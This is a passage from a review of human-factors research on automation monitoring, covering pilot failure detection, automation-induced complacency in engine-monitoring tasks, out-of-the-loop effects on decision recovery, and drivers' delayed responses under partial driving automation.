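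### Which signs the pilots used

Pilots detected the engine failure equally fast with the autopilot and by hand, but they noticed different signs. With the autopilot on, 13 noticed the drop in engine pressure, five noticed the falling airspeed and two noticed the aircraft's movement. When flying by hand, 13 noticed the aircraft's movement or the need to correct it, and seven noticed the pressure gauge. The researchers suggest that the autopilot weakened the signs from movement but left pilots more attention for the gauges. This fits Rouse's rule, with the benefits of controlling and monitoring roughly cancelling out.

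The comparison also favoured the autopilot because it did not control the throttles or the rudder. Pilots who were "monitoring" still managed their own speed, so they were partly in control, and they could see the aircraft yaw. A modern airliner's autopilot and automatic throttle can do more, and might make such a failure harder to detect.

Icing was a purer test because it gave no clear sign on the instruments. All 20 pilots said that, when flying by hand, they noticed it because they had to keep adjusting the trim, which holds the nose at a chosen angle, to keep the nose down. Some tested their suspicion by letting go of the controls and watching how the aircraft responded, as Kessel and Wickens had said people in active control could do. The two pilots who noticed late when flying by hand seem to have corrected for the icing without realising it, the danger of adaptation that the tracking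 researchers had described.

Pilots who noticed a failure did not always diagnose it correctly. Every pilot correctly identified the engine failure, but only six named icing as a plausible cause. Others suspected a jammed elevator, a fault in the trim system or a shift in the cargo. Those mistakes could matter because ice and a jammed control require different responses.

### Hands on the controls

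The largest difference in the experiment was between two groups of pilots who both used the autopilot. In the icing scenario, 13 of these 20 pilots kept their hands on the control column, which moved whenever the autopilot steered. Their median detection time was 69 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for the other seven (p = .008). Two of the 13 failed to notice the problem before the stall, compared with six of the seven.

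The joystick experiments did not test monitors who could feel the autopilot's movements without making them, and these results come close to such a test. The median was 69 seconds for pilots who monitored with their hands on the column and 74 seconds for the whole group when flying by hand. If feeling the movement is enough to alert pilots, they may not need to fly by hand to benefit from it.

But the researchers did not assign the pilots' hand positions. Pilots who rest their hands on the column may also be more careful monitors who might have noticed sooner anyway. Some pilots said that their employers recommend keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet, so the habit may partly reflect company training. Randomly assigning half the pilots to keep their hands on the column would separate the effect of touch from differences between the pilots.

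Touch did not help pilots detect the engine failure. At least 12 had their hands on the column during that scenario on autopilot, and none said its movement alerted them. The column took 60 seconds to roll 30 degrees. When the average pilot reported the fault, after 20 seconds, the column had probably moved only about 10 degrees, whereas the pressure reading had already finished falling.

The results also call for caution because the pilots flew alone in an unfamiliar light aircraft, and three of them showed signs of recognising a fault when they met it again. They had agreed to call out anything odd, so they were probably more alert than pilots on a routine flight. A jet airliner would probably have given a warning in both scenarios. The paper concludes that manual flight improves the detection of faults like icing, but its abstract makes the more defensible claim that manual flight "does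 not necessarily improve detection".

Cockpit design determines whether touch can help pilots detect a failure. In most aircraft the controls move with the autopilot, but van den Eijkel and colleagues report that newer models are switching to electronic controls that stay still. With such controls, a pilot using the autopilot would have had almost no sign of the icing before the stall began.

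## Engine monitoring: missed automation failures and a short return to manual control

Designers usually automate a task so that the operator can do other work. The operator still has to back up the automation, and the other work competes for attention. In the early 1990s the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America in Washington studied how well operators in this situation notice automation failures.

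### Backing up an automatic monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants do three tasks at once in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a tracking task with a joystick, switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel in the main tanks at a set level, and monitored the engines. An automatic routine did most of the engine monitoring for them.

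Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the engine task in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Four gauges showed temperatures and pressures, and their pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. During a malfunction, one pointer wavered around a different point. If the automation detected this, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. After ten seconds the computer reset the gauge, even if the participant had not noticed the fault.

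The researchers also had people do the engine task by hand, without the automatic routine. This still meant watching gauges and pressing keys. Nobody steered the engines, so nobody could feel a fault through a joystick or compare the engines' response with their own inputs. The explanations for the controllers' advantage in the tracking experiments therefore don't apply here. The manual and automated conditions differed in whether the person was the only monitor or a backup to the automatic routine.

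In a paper in Morrison's (1993) collection, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, Parasuraman's group reports that people detected over 75 percent of malfunctions by hand, but only about 32 percent of those that the automation missed. The drop was apparent after about 20 minutes with the automation. Gawron, citing a later summary by the same group, gives figures of 70 percent and under 40 percent.

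When the researchers removed the tracking and fuel tasks, people backing up the automation detected its failures very efficiently. They could evidently recognise a shifted pointer, and they missed so many failures in the main experiment because they had other tasks to do.

With a person monitoring this poorly, automation can be worse than none. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At the lower of two reliability levels, the automation caught nine. If the person caught 32 percent of the other seven, the two together caught about 11.2, or 70 percent, which is less than a person catches working by hand. At the higher level, the automation caught 14 and the person would have added about 0.6 at the same rate, for a total of 92 percent. The combined score is therefore high when the automation is good, even though the person fails to catch about two-thirds of the malfunctions the automation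 misses.

Eight experienced pilots also did worse as backups to the automation, catching about 55 percent of its failures compared with about 70 percent of malfunctions when they monitored by hand. The researchers emphasised that pilots and non-pilots showed the same pattern, but the detection rate fell by about 15 percentage points for pilots and more than 40 for non-pilots. The pilots may have done better as backups because they were more used to dividing their attention or quicker to doubt the automation. Greater skill at spotting a shifted pointer probably doesn't explain the difference, since the pilots were no better than the non-pilots by hand. With only eight pilots and 12 non-pilots, the study can't settle how large the difference is.

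### Constant and changing reliability

The 1992 report describes an experiment on why people back up automation so badly. Its 24 participants practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then spent four 30-minute sessions doing the tracking and fuel tasks while backing up the engine automation. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5 percent (14 of 16 malfunctions) or 56.25 percent (9 of 16) throughout for some participants, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

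Parasuraman and his colleagues expected constant reliability to be more dangerous than variable reliability. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and each similar encounter strengthens that view. Automation that always behaves the same way gives them no reason to revise that view.

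The results fitted the prediction. The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in all 11 blocks after that. After the fourth block, people whose automation changed in reliability detected more than 80 percent of its failures, about as many as people detect under manual control. Detection stayed low among people whose automation had constant reliability. The two groups responded equally quickly and did the tracking and fuel tasks equally well, so the better monitors did not detect more failures by responding more slowly or neglecting the other tasks.

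In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off completely to imitate a catastrophic failure. The people who had worked with constant reliability improved, but they did not fully lose the habits they had formed over the previous 100 minutes and still did not catch up with the others.

The finding explains something about how people monitor automation but offers designers little remedy. They could vary the reliability of good automation only by making it worse some of the time, which is close to the deliberate failures that Bainbridge rejected.

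The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. This surprised the researchers, because people whose automation missed seven faults in each block had many more reminders to look than people whose automation missed two. But only about six people worked at each constant level, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In another experiment that Gawron describes, people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) had 96 participants monitor three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, and found that detection hardly changed with reliability. Detection got worse when the workload was high, which agrees with Parasuraman's results.

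### Is it a mistake to look less often?

Parasuraman's group called the poor monitoring complacency, a term from aviation. NASA's incident-reporting system used it for a lack of vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". By this definition, checking a machine less often is complacent only if the assumption is unjustified, and it may be a sensible use of time when the machine rarely fails.

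Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers can't infer complacency from missed failures, because even an ideal monitor who has other work will miss some. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that people look less often.

The engine task shows why the number of misses is not enough. Each fault lasted ten seconds. Suppose a participant glances at the gauges at regular intervals and always recognises a fault when they see one. If they glance every ten seconds or more often, they catch everything. If they glance less often, then

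share of faults caught = 10 / seconds between glances

A glance every 13 seconds gives a detection rate of about 75 percent, the same as working by hand, and a glance every 31 seconds gives 32 percent, the same as backing up the automation. Whether 31 seconds is too long depends on how much each glance disrupts the joystick task, since the person has to look away from it. A person who glanced every ten seconds would make 60 glances in a block, catching two faults with the more reliable automation and seven with the less reliable automation.

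The researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, but also made them responsible for faults that the automation missed. They did not say how much a missed fault mattered compared with a badly tracked target. A participant who closely followed the instruction to focus on tracking and fuel would look complacent when judged on detecting faults.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tested the objection by calculating the best way to divide attention in a similar simulation and comparing it with what people had done. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. Departing from that pattern hurt performance more among people with constant, highly reliable automation, so some of their misses were avoidable. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing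 trust had been making them complacent, it should have become less efficient.

This supports only part of the objection. People did not look at the gauges as well as they could have, but the reason may not have been complacency. They may have needed time to learn how to share their attention between three unfamiliar tasks. The model's conclusion also depends on how heavily the modellers weighted each kind of error, and different weights could make the same behaviour look better or worse.

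Eye-tracking studies have mixed results on how closely people's attention to automation follows its reliability. In the 2019 experiment with three displays, participants spread their attention roughly equally, although one display failed six times as often as another. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues tested a wider range of reliability, from automation that never worked to automation that always did. Over 90 minutes, people looked more and more at the automation that never worked and less and less at the automation that always worked. They looked less as their trust in the automation grew. People adjust sensibly to extremes, but perhaps not to the difference between a machine that usually works and one that nearly always does.

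The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* keeps the term complacency but explains it mainly through attention. It concludes that both beginners and experts are prone to complacency and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### One failure in a whole session

Even the more reliable automation in these experiments failed every five minutes, far more often than anybody would accept in an aircraft. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman used only one failure. People noticed it more often in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. Participants whose failure came early had had less time to get used to the automation working and were also fresher, so the result fits both growing trust and the ordinary vigilance decrement.

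*Near-Perfect Automation* used a similar design with 73 participants, who monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation's only errors were one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants identified the miss, while 67 percent identified the false alarm. Participants in the 2019 experiment also overlooked the automation's misses more often than its false alarms, by a factor of about two and a half.

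A false alarm draws a person's attention to where the mistake is, but a miss leaves the display looking normal, like the green light in the engine task. A person can find a miss only by checking when there seems to be no reason to. A study that mostly tests false alarms will therefore make people look like much better monitors than one that tests misses. Someone's success at catching false alarms is also little evidence that they will catch failures that produce no signal.

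### The air traffic study that found no loss

In one earlier experiment, serving as a backup to automation seemed to do no harm. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. For half the students, a computer aid announced these situations but failed to announce two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

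The 20 aided students faced 40 missed conflicts in all and found 35. The 20 unaided students found 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the aided students would come to depend on the computer and do worse, but concluded that the data did not support this.

Their response times tell a less comfortable story.

| | First conflict missed by the aid | Last conflict missed by the aid |
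|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Students without it | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The aided students took twice as long to find the first conflict, a statistically significant difference, and a few took very long. By the end of the session the gap had almost closed, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down, while the aided students remained slow. Searching for conflicts without help is tiring, and across all conflicts the unaided students' average time rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second.

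The two results disagree less than they appear to from their headline figures, because the tasks had different time limits. Thackray and Touchstone's conflicts stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a student who took a minute to respond was still credited with a detection. In Parasuraman's engine task the limit was ten seconds. With a shorter limit, some of the aided students' slow responses would have counted as misses, and Thackray and Touchstone might have reported a loss in detection.

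The aided students also had a reason to keep looking, because the aid did not announce the second problem both groups had to watch for, which was three Xs replacing an aircraft's altitude. The Xs appeared in the same small blocks of text that revealed the conflicts, so students who looked for one were likely to see the other. Both groups spotted the Xs as quickly at the end of the two hours as at the beginning. But in the engine task, the remaining work was in other windows and drew people's eyes away from the gauges.

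Thackray and Touchstone also noted that they had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, and that students tend to take such simulations seriously. They thought a firm answer might need long field studies in which researchers introduce rare failures into real or highly realistic work.

### Ten minutes of manual control

If people monitor badly because their attention has drifted from the automated task, doing the task manually for a while might restore their attention. Adaptive automation shifts tasks back and forth between person and machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short return to manual control improves monitoring afterwards.

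Their participants completed three 30-minute sessions of the same simulation, tracking and managing fuel by hand while backing up the engine automation. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes and then went back to monitoring the automation. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. The control group never did the engine task by hand during the sessions.

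In the 1993 account in Morrison's collection, which covers 18 non-pilots, all three groups detected about 35 percent of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual control, two of the groups detected about 62 percent. The control group, which spent as long with the simulation but had no manual control, did not improve in the same way. A companion paper in the collection reports that, in the first block after the manual control period, detection was about 60 percent with manual control and roughly 30 percent without it.

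The two methods of choosing when to return the task worked equally well, but they may hardly have differed in practice. The companion paper gives the required standard as 57 percent, and the average was about 35, so most of the second group probably fell short and got the same ten minutes of manual control as everyone in the first. The first group's result is easier to interpret because its members took over whatever their scores. Members of the second group took over because they had scored poorly, and low scores can improve without any intervention.

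In a separate comparison, experienced pilots who did the engine task by hand for ten minutes also monitored significantly better afterwards than those who did not.

The benefit faded over the following blocks. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which non-pilots returned to manual control of the engine task twice, in the fifth and eighth ten-minute blocks. Detection rose again after the second return, and overall detection after the first return stayed above its starting level. The researchers suggested that designers could set the interval between returns based on how good monitoring needs to be.

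A later study, Jones's *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (2007), divided 54 undergraduates between a group that repeatedly took back the engine task for five minutes and a group that never did. The automation was 30, 60 or 90 percent reliable. Participants detected more malfunctions while doing the task by hand, but the improvement did not last when the automation resumed.

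Five minutes may have been too short, since Parasuraman's participants had ten. But Jones tested more people than the 1993 account describes, and the result in her dissertation gives reason to doubt the claim in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* that the value of intermittently returning control is empirically well understood. That paper, which presents a computer model of the effect, says the field lacked a strong psychological theory.

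### What the ten minutes restored

A short period of manual control could improve monitoring by refreshing a skill, redirecting attention, or bringing a person's trust in the automation closer to its actual reliability (calibration).

Skill is the least likely explanation. Recognising a shifted pointer is easy, people did it well after ten minutes' practice, and they were unlikely to forget it in forty minutes. People who had nothing else to do also caught the automation's failures without any return to manual control. In the 1978 transfer experiment, by contrast, students spent three days learning how a system responded to a joystick before they monitored it.

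Participants' calibration may have improved, but the manual period was a poor way to improve it. The automatic routine was off while they did the engine task by hand, so they learned nothing new about how often it missed a fault. They may have learned how common malfunctions were and what an unannounced one looked like. That could have made them realise how many they had been missing, but the researchers did not ask them.

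Attention explains most of the results. During the manual spell, people had to look at the gauges regularly or miss nearly everything, and they seem to have kept the habit for a while after the automation took over. The tracking and fuel tasks then gradually took their attention away from the gauges again, which would explain why the benefit faded and why a second spell renewed it.

Avril and colleagues' eye-tracking results point the same way. One of the two conditions they compared added planned periods of manual control to the automation. These periods made changes in where people looked much smaller, though people still looked increasingly at the automation that never worked and decreasingly at the automation that always did. Both changes were sensible responses to the automation's reliability, so manual control seems to have kept people's looking steady rather than matched it more closely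 to how far they should trust the machine.

A more direct test would replace the period of manual control with different treatments for different groups. One group could learn its own score, another could hear how many failures the automation had missed, and a third could rest for ten minutes. If telling people their scores worked as well as manual control, designers would have a simpler remedy. The control group in the 1996 experiment had none of these treatments, so its poor results show only that continuing as before does not help.

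If the ten minutes of manual control worked by restoring attention, the single hands-on period per shift that Bainbridge proposed would be too little, because a benefit that fades within an hour would require several.

Those periods have a cost, because the automation is not catching faults while the person works by hand. Suppose the automation catches 14 of the 16 malfunctions in a block, and the person's detection rates are those from the experiments:

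| Ten-minute block | Caught by automation | Caught by the person | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, before | 14 | 35% of 2 = 0.7 | 14.7 |
| By hand | 0 | 75% of 16 = 12 | 12.0 |
| Monitoring, after | 14 | 62% of 2 = 1.2 | 15.2 |

During the manual block, 2.7 more malfunctions are missed than would have been under monitoring, and each later block has about half a miss fewer. The improvement would have to last, undiminished, for about 50 minutes to make up for the extra misses, and in the experiments it faded sooner. If the automation catches only nine of the 16 malfunctions, the total caught is 11.5 before the manual block, 12 during it and 13.3 afterwards, so manual control helps even while it is going on.

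The better the automation, then, the smaller the net gain in faults caught from a period of manual control, even though people have the least reason to check automation when it is good. One solution is to keep the automatic monitor running in the background during manual control, so that it corrects whatever the person misses. Another is to schedule manual control for a time when a missed fault would do little harm.

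In another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants could hand the tracking task to the automation for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. According to the preliminary analysis, those who switched more often performed worse on all the tasks the researchers could compare. Performance suffered less when participants chose when to switch than when the computer chose.

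## Out of the loop: slower decisions after automation fails, in navigation and driving

People backing up the engine automation only had to press a key once they saw a fault. But when automation makes decisions, an operator who knows it has failed still has to make the next decision without it. Mica Endsley, who wrote the formal definition of situation awareness, and her colleague Esin Kiris reported an experiment on this problem in 1995.

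### A navigation aid that stops working

Their participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Endsley and Kiris compared five ways of dividing the work:

| Level of control | The expert system | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Does nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Recommends an option | Decides and acts |
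| Consensual | Chooses an option | Must agree before the system acts |
| Monitored | Chooses and acts | Can veto the choice |
| Full automation | Chooses and acts | Cannot intervene |

Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People who had worked with more automation generally took longer to decide. They had also been less aware of the situation while the system was running.

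Endsley's method for measuring awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays, asks the participant about the state of the system and compares the answers with what the simulation recorded. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (Kaber, 2000) describes a version for airline pilots with about 45 questions, which cover the three parts of Endsley's definition of awareness. Twenty concern what the pilot has perceived, such as the current altitude, 16 concern what it means and nine concern what will happen next.

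The technique tests what people know instead of how aware they feel. But it can underestimate their awareness, because someone who knows where to find a number has little reason to memorise it.

In the navigation task, automation reduced people's comprehension but not their perception. They knew the facts on the screen about as well as people who decided for themselves, but they understood less about what those facts meant. Suppose the display shows that the northern road is 40 kilometres shorter and has roadworks. Both a manual navigator and someone monitoring the expert system can report this, but the manual navigator has also worked out that the roadworks will take more time than the shorter distance saves. If the expert system fails then, the manual navigator can choose the southern road immediately, while the person monitoring has to start comparing the roads.

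Endsley and Kiris considered whether the out-of-the-loop problem arises because operators lose skill, watch less carefully because of poor vigilance or complacency, receive different feedback, or process information passively. They concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness. If people had stopped watching, they would have missed the facts as well as their meaning, and one experiment is too short for skills to fade as they might over years. Someone watching a computer decide can read the facts without combining them, but would have to combine them to make the decision themselves.

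Differences in practice may also explain the slower decisions. The people at the manual level had spent the earlier trials making the kind of decision that everyone had to make after the failure. They may have been quicker partly because of this practice, regardless of how well they understood the situation at the time.

The expert system had plainly stopped helping, so participants did not have to detect the failure. They spent the extra time deciding, which means the experiment measures recovery from the failure, not detection of it.

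### Which part of the job the machine takes

Endsley and David Kaber then examined which parts of a task a designer can safely automate. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they divided a task into watching the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people did a simulated control task with different combinations of these parts automated, during which the automation failed several times.

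People benefited most from automation that carried out the chosen action, but only while it worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

By contrast, automating the selection of an option reduced workload and increased situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. This is hard to reconcile with the 1995 result, in which people were less aware when the computer made the choice. The 1999 task may have required more attention, so a lower workload left people freer to follow what was happening. Awareness may also depend on the particular task more than either experiment could show.

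In the 1999 experiment, having people generate options together with the computer worked significantly worse than leaving the job to either one alone, though designers might hope that sharing the work would keep people involved.

Kaber matched several of these levels to the controls of the MD-11, a large jet airliner. At the level called batch processing, the pilot sets a speed, heading and altitude, and the autopilot holds them. Under supervisory control, the system flies the whole route, but the pilot can step in and program a new one. The pilot decides much more under batch processing, but both levels take away the physical flying. If Endsley and Kaber's result applies in a cockpit, even a simple autopilot removes the part of the job that matters most for recovering from an automation failure.

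### Does more automation mean a worse recovery?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared different amounts of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which was higher if a system did more of a given part of the job or took over later parts, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. They expected that more automation would help more while it worked and leave people worse off when it failed. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

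They measured the relationship in each experiment with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to +1. A tau of −1 for performance after a failure would mean that every increase in automation made performance worse. The 1995 navigation experiment had five levels of automation, which make ten possible pairs. Its tau for performance after the failure was −0.84. That value arises if the more automated level did worse in seven of the pairs and the levels tied in the other three:

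τ = −7 / √(10 × 7) = −0.84

Across the experiments, the average tau was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it failed and −0.29 for situation awareness. All three were statistically significant in one-sided tests and were consistent with the lumberjack effect. But only nine of the 18 experiments tested people after a failure. In five of these, more automation went with worse performance, in three it made practically no difference, and in one it went with slightly better performance.

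The lumberjack effect seemed much stronger when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Onnasch and colleagues reported an average tau of −0.90 after a breakdown for the six experiments that included this change. They suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and compared this with the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. Endsley and Kiris gave much the same explanation in terms of passive processing.

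The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Onnasch and colleagues list a result after a breakdown for only two of the six experiments, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary may well exist, but two similar experiments are not enough to establish it.

Ranking systems by their degree of automation can also hide real effects. Endsley and Kaber found that people recovered less well when automation had been carrying out the actions, yet in the meta-analysis their experiment has a tau of only 0.025 for performance after a breakdown. Their result depended on which part of the job was automated, and a single scale from less to more automation cannot represent that.

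Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic control-room simulators, doubt that such scales are useful in complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. They compare those four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators dealt with complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator at four levels of automation. The table gives the tau for each experiment.

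| Participants | While the automation worked | After a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their expertise | −0.82 | No result | 0 |
| Military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | No result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | No result | No result |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | No result | +1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence that the degree of automation has a predictable effect in complex work. This is a fair conclusion about routine work, where experiments with professionals have produced conflicting results. The nuclear operators were also more aware under more automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

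But the table contains almost no evidence about failures. Only the air traffic controllers faced a complete breakdown, and the nuclear experiment has no result for one. These null findings therefore do not show that professionals recover well from an automation failure. The evidence that people recover worse comes mainly from students, who were the participants in eight of the nine experiments that tested it. Professionals may have more skill, and pilots' performance did drop less than non-pilots' in Parasuraman's engine task.

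Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that the automation in real equipment does not fit into ordered levels. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had defined a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. Several airlines gave up the hierarchy because pilots can combine the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle in ways that have no natural order. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a software architect asked whether anyone found the idea of levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes.

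Kaber, who had helped develop the levels of automation, had questioned how well they predict people's performance. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that designers could still use the trade-off model if researchers simplified it in some ways and elaborated it in others. His reply addresses only some of Kaber's concerns. What people have stopped doing is probably a better guide to how they will cope with a particular failure than how automated the system is overall.

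### What it means for a driver to be out of the loop

Drivers now face the same problem in cars with partial (Level 2) automation. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary.

Merat and colleagues trace the phrase "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for controlling aircraft by computer. They found that some researchers used it for drivers who had given up the wheel and pedals, and others for drivers who had stopped paying attention. They define drivers as out of the loop when they are not monitoring the road, whether or not they control the car. Someone who steers by hand while reading a text message is therefore out of the loop, but someone who watches the road carefully while the car steers is on the loop.

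Merat and colleagues also divide driving into three nested control loops. The innermost is moment-to-moment steering, braking and accelerating. The middle loop contains manoeuvres such as changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, and the outermost is choosing the route. Partial automation takes over most of the innermost loop. As in the tracking task, this removes the need to keep looking, because the car no longer drifts off course immediately when the driver looks away.

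Drivers who do keep watching may still lose information. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people looked further ahead when the car was steering, and moved their eyes to new points on the road sooner. It suggests this is because drivers who steer can use their own movements to predict where the car will go, while those who watch have to make up for losing that prediction. The eye movements fit this explanation but do not prove it. Wickens and Kessel make a similar point about controllers knowing their own inputs.

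### Crashing while watching the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reminding drivers to watch the road is enough to prevent crashes. Its participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself around a Swedish test track, following another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour.

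After 30 minutes of nearly faultless driving, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The drivers could have seen the object from a bend about 14 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it again. When that car swerved, they had about three seconds to brake or steer.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people to supervise the car but gave them few details about its limits. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the car in front swerved. The automation braked for the object in this experiment, so nobody hit it. In the other two experiments it did not brake, and the researchers tried to keep drivers attentive with instructions and reminders:

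| Experiment | Instructions | Reminders | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two-page manual on the car's limits | Watch the road | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Half-hour class with videos | Watch the road | 7 of 30 |
| 3 | Half-hour class with videos | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 |

In total, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed. The reminders did get people to look at the road, and nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. But all five people who crashed in that experiment were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. The class in the third experiment explained that the car could not detect objects on the road, yet about the same proportion crashed. Of the nine people who crashed after reminders to hold the wheel, seven were holding it.

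Most drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Several drivers in the two experiments explained that they had trusted the car to deal with the object. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. Drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have exaggerated their earlier trust to explain why they had done nothing. Even so, their accounts suggest that many had seen the object but wrongly predicted how the car would respond.

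This problem is closer to Endsley and Kiris's result, in which people knew the facts but understood them less well, than to the engine monitoring experiments, where people missed faults because they were busy with other tasks. The drivers' mistake was in projecting what would happen next, the last part of situation awareness. In Merat and colleagues' terms, a driver can be on the loop and still fail to take control.

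Attention still mattered a great deal. Based on the percentages Victor and colleagues give for the third experiment, about nine of the 60 drivers looked away at some point in the last five seconds, and six of them crashed. Ten of the 51 who kept watching also crashed, so the crash rate was about 67 percent for drivers who looked away and 20 percent for those who did not. Reminders to watch the road are worth having, but crashes would remain a serious problem even if every driver obeyed them.

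The experiments had no manual-driving group, so they cannot show how many people would have hit the object without automation. Some participants also had reasons not to worry. They knew they were in a test and had two test leaders in the car, one acting as a safety driver, and the balloon did not look like a real car. Two of the five who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

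An earlier failure did not make the drivers in the second experiment cautious enough. Fifteen minutes before they reached the garbage bag, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing. Victor and colleagues suggest that people may have regained their trust in those 15 minutes, or that experience with one kind of failure may not help with another. Drivers may also have learned from the drift that they didn't need to act, because the car returned to its lane by itself if they left it alone.

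### Seeing a hazard as early but acting later

Studies of how partial automation affects drivers have had mixed results, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to conduct a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies had found an unsuitable mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

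*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a University of Leeds experiment, measured both when drivers saw a hazard and when they acted. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town at 30 miles per hour. Each person completed four drives, by hand and with hands-off automation, in daylight and after dark. Each drive included six events. In three, a pedestrian crossed the road or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path, and in the other three the pedestrian or car stopped in time.

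The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect hazards. They used eye-tracking glasses to find when each driver first looked at the hazard, and recorded the first significant braking or steering. The automation did not change how soon drivers looked at the three real hazards, but it delayed their response to all three. The table gives the average response time in seconds from the moment the event became an actual hazard. A negative number means drivers acted before that moment.

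| Hazard | Driving by hand | With automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Oncoming car | −1.64 | −0.59 | 1.05 |

A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 13 metres per second, so it would cover 9 to 14 metres during these delays. The drivers were also less likely to react to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb when the automation was on. They more often waited until something went wrong, whereas they tended to act on signs of possible trouble when driving by hand.

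Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the car to respond despite what they had been told, as in Victor's experiments. They also point out that drivers with their hands off the wheel need time to take control.

The instructions provide another explanation. The researchers asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking or turning the wheel switched it off. A driver who waited to see whether a pedestrian would cross may simply have been following that instruction. The response measure could also have favoured manual driving, because it counted any wheel turn of more than two degrees, and people steering by hand may sometimes turn the wheel that far without reacting to anything.

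These drivers met a possible hazard about once a minute on drives of about nine minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert. Staying alert may be harder on longer drives. Lee and colleagues describe a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, in which people pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Overall, people did about as well with partial automation as when driving by hand. But with automation, their ability to tell hazards from harmless events fell more steeply as the drive went on, and they raised more false alarms. Researchers could easily miss these effects in a short test.

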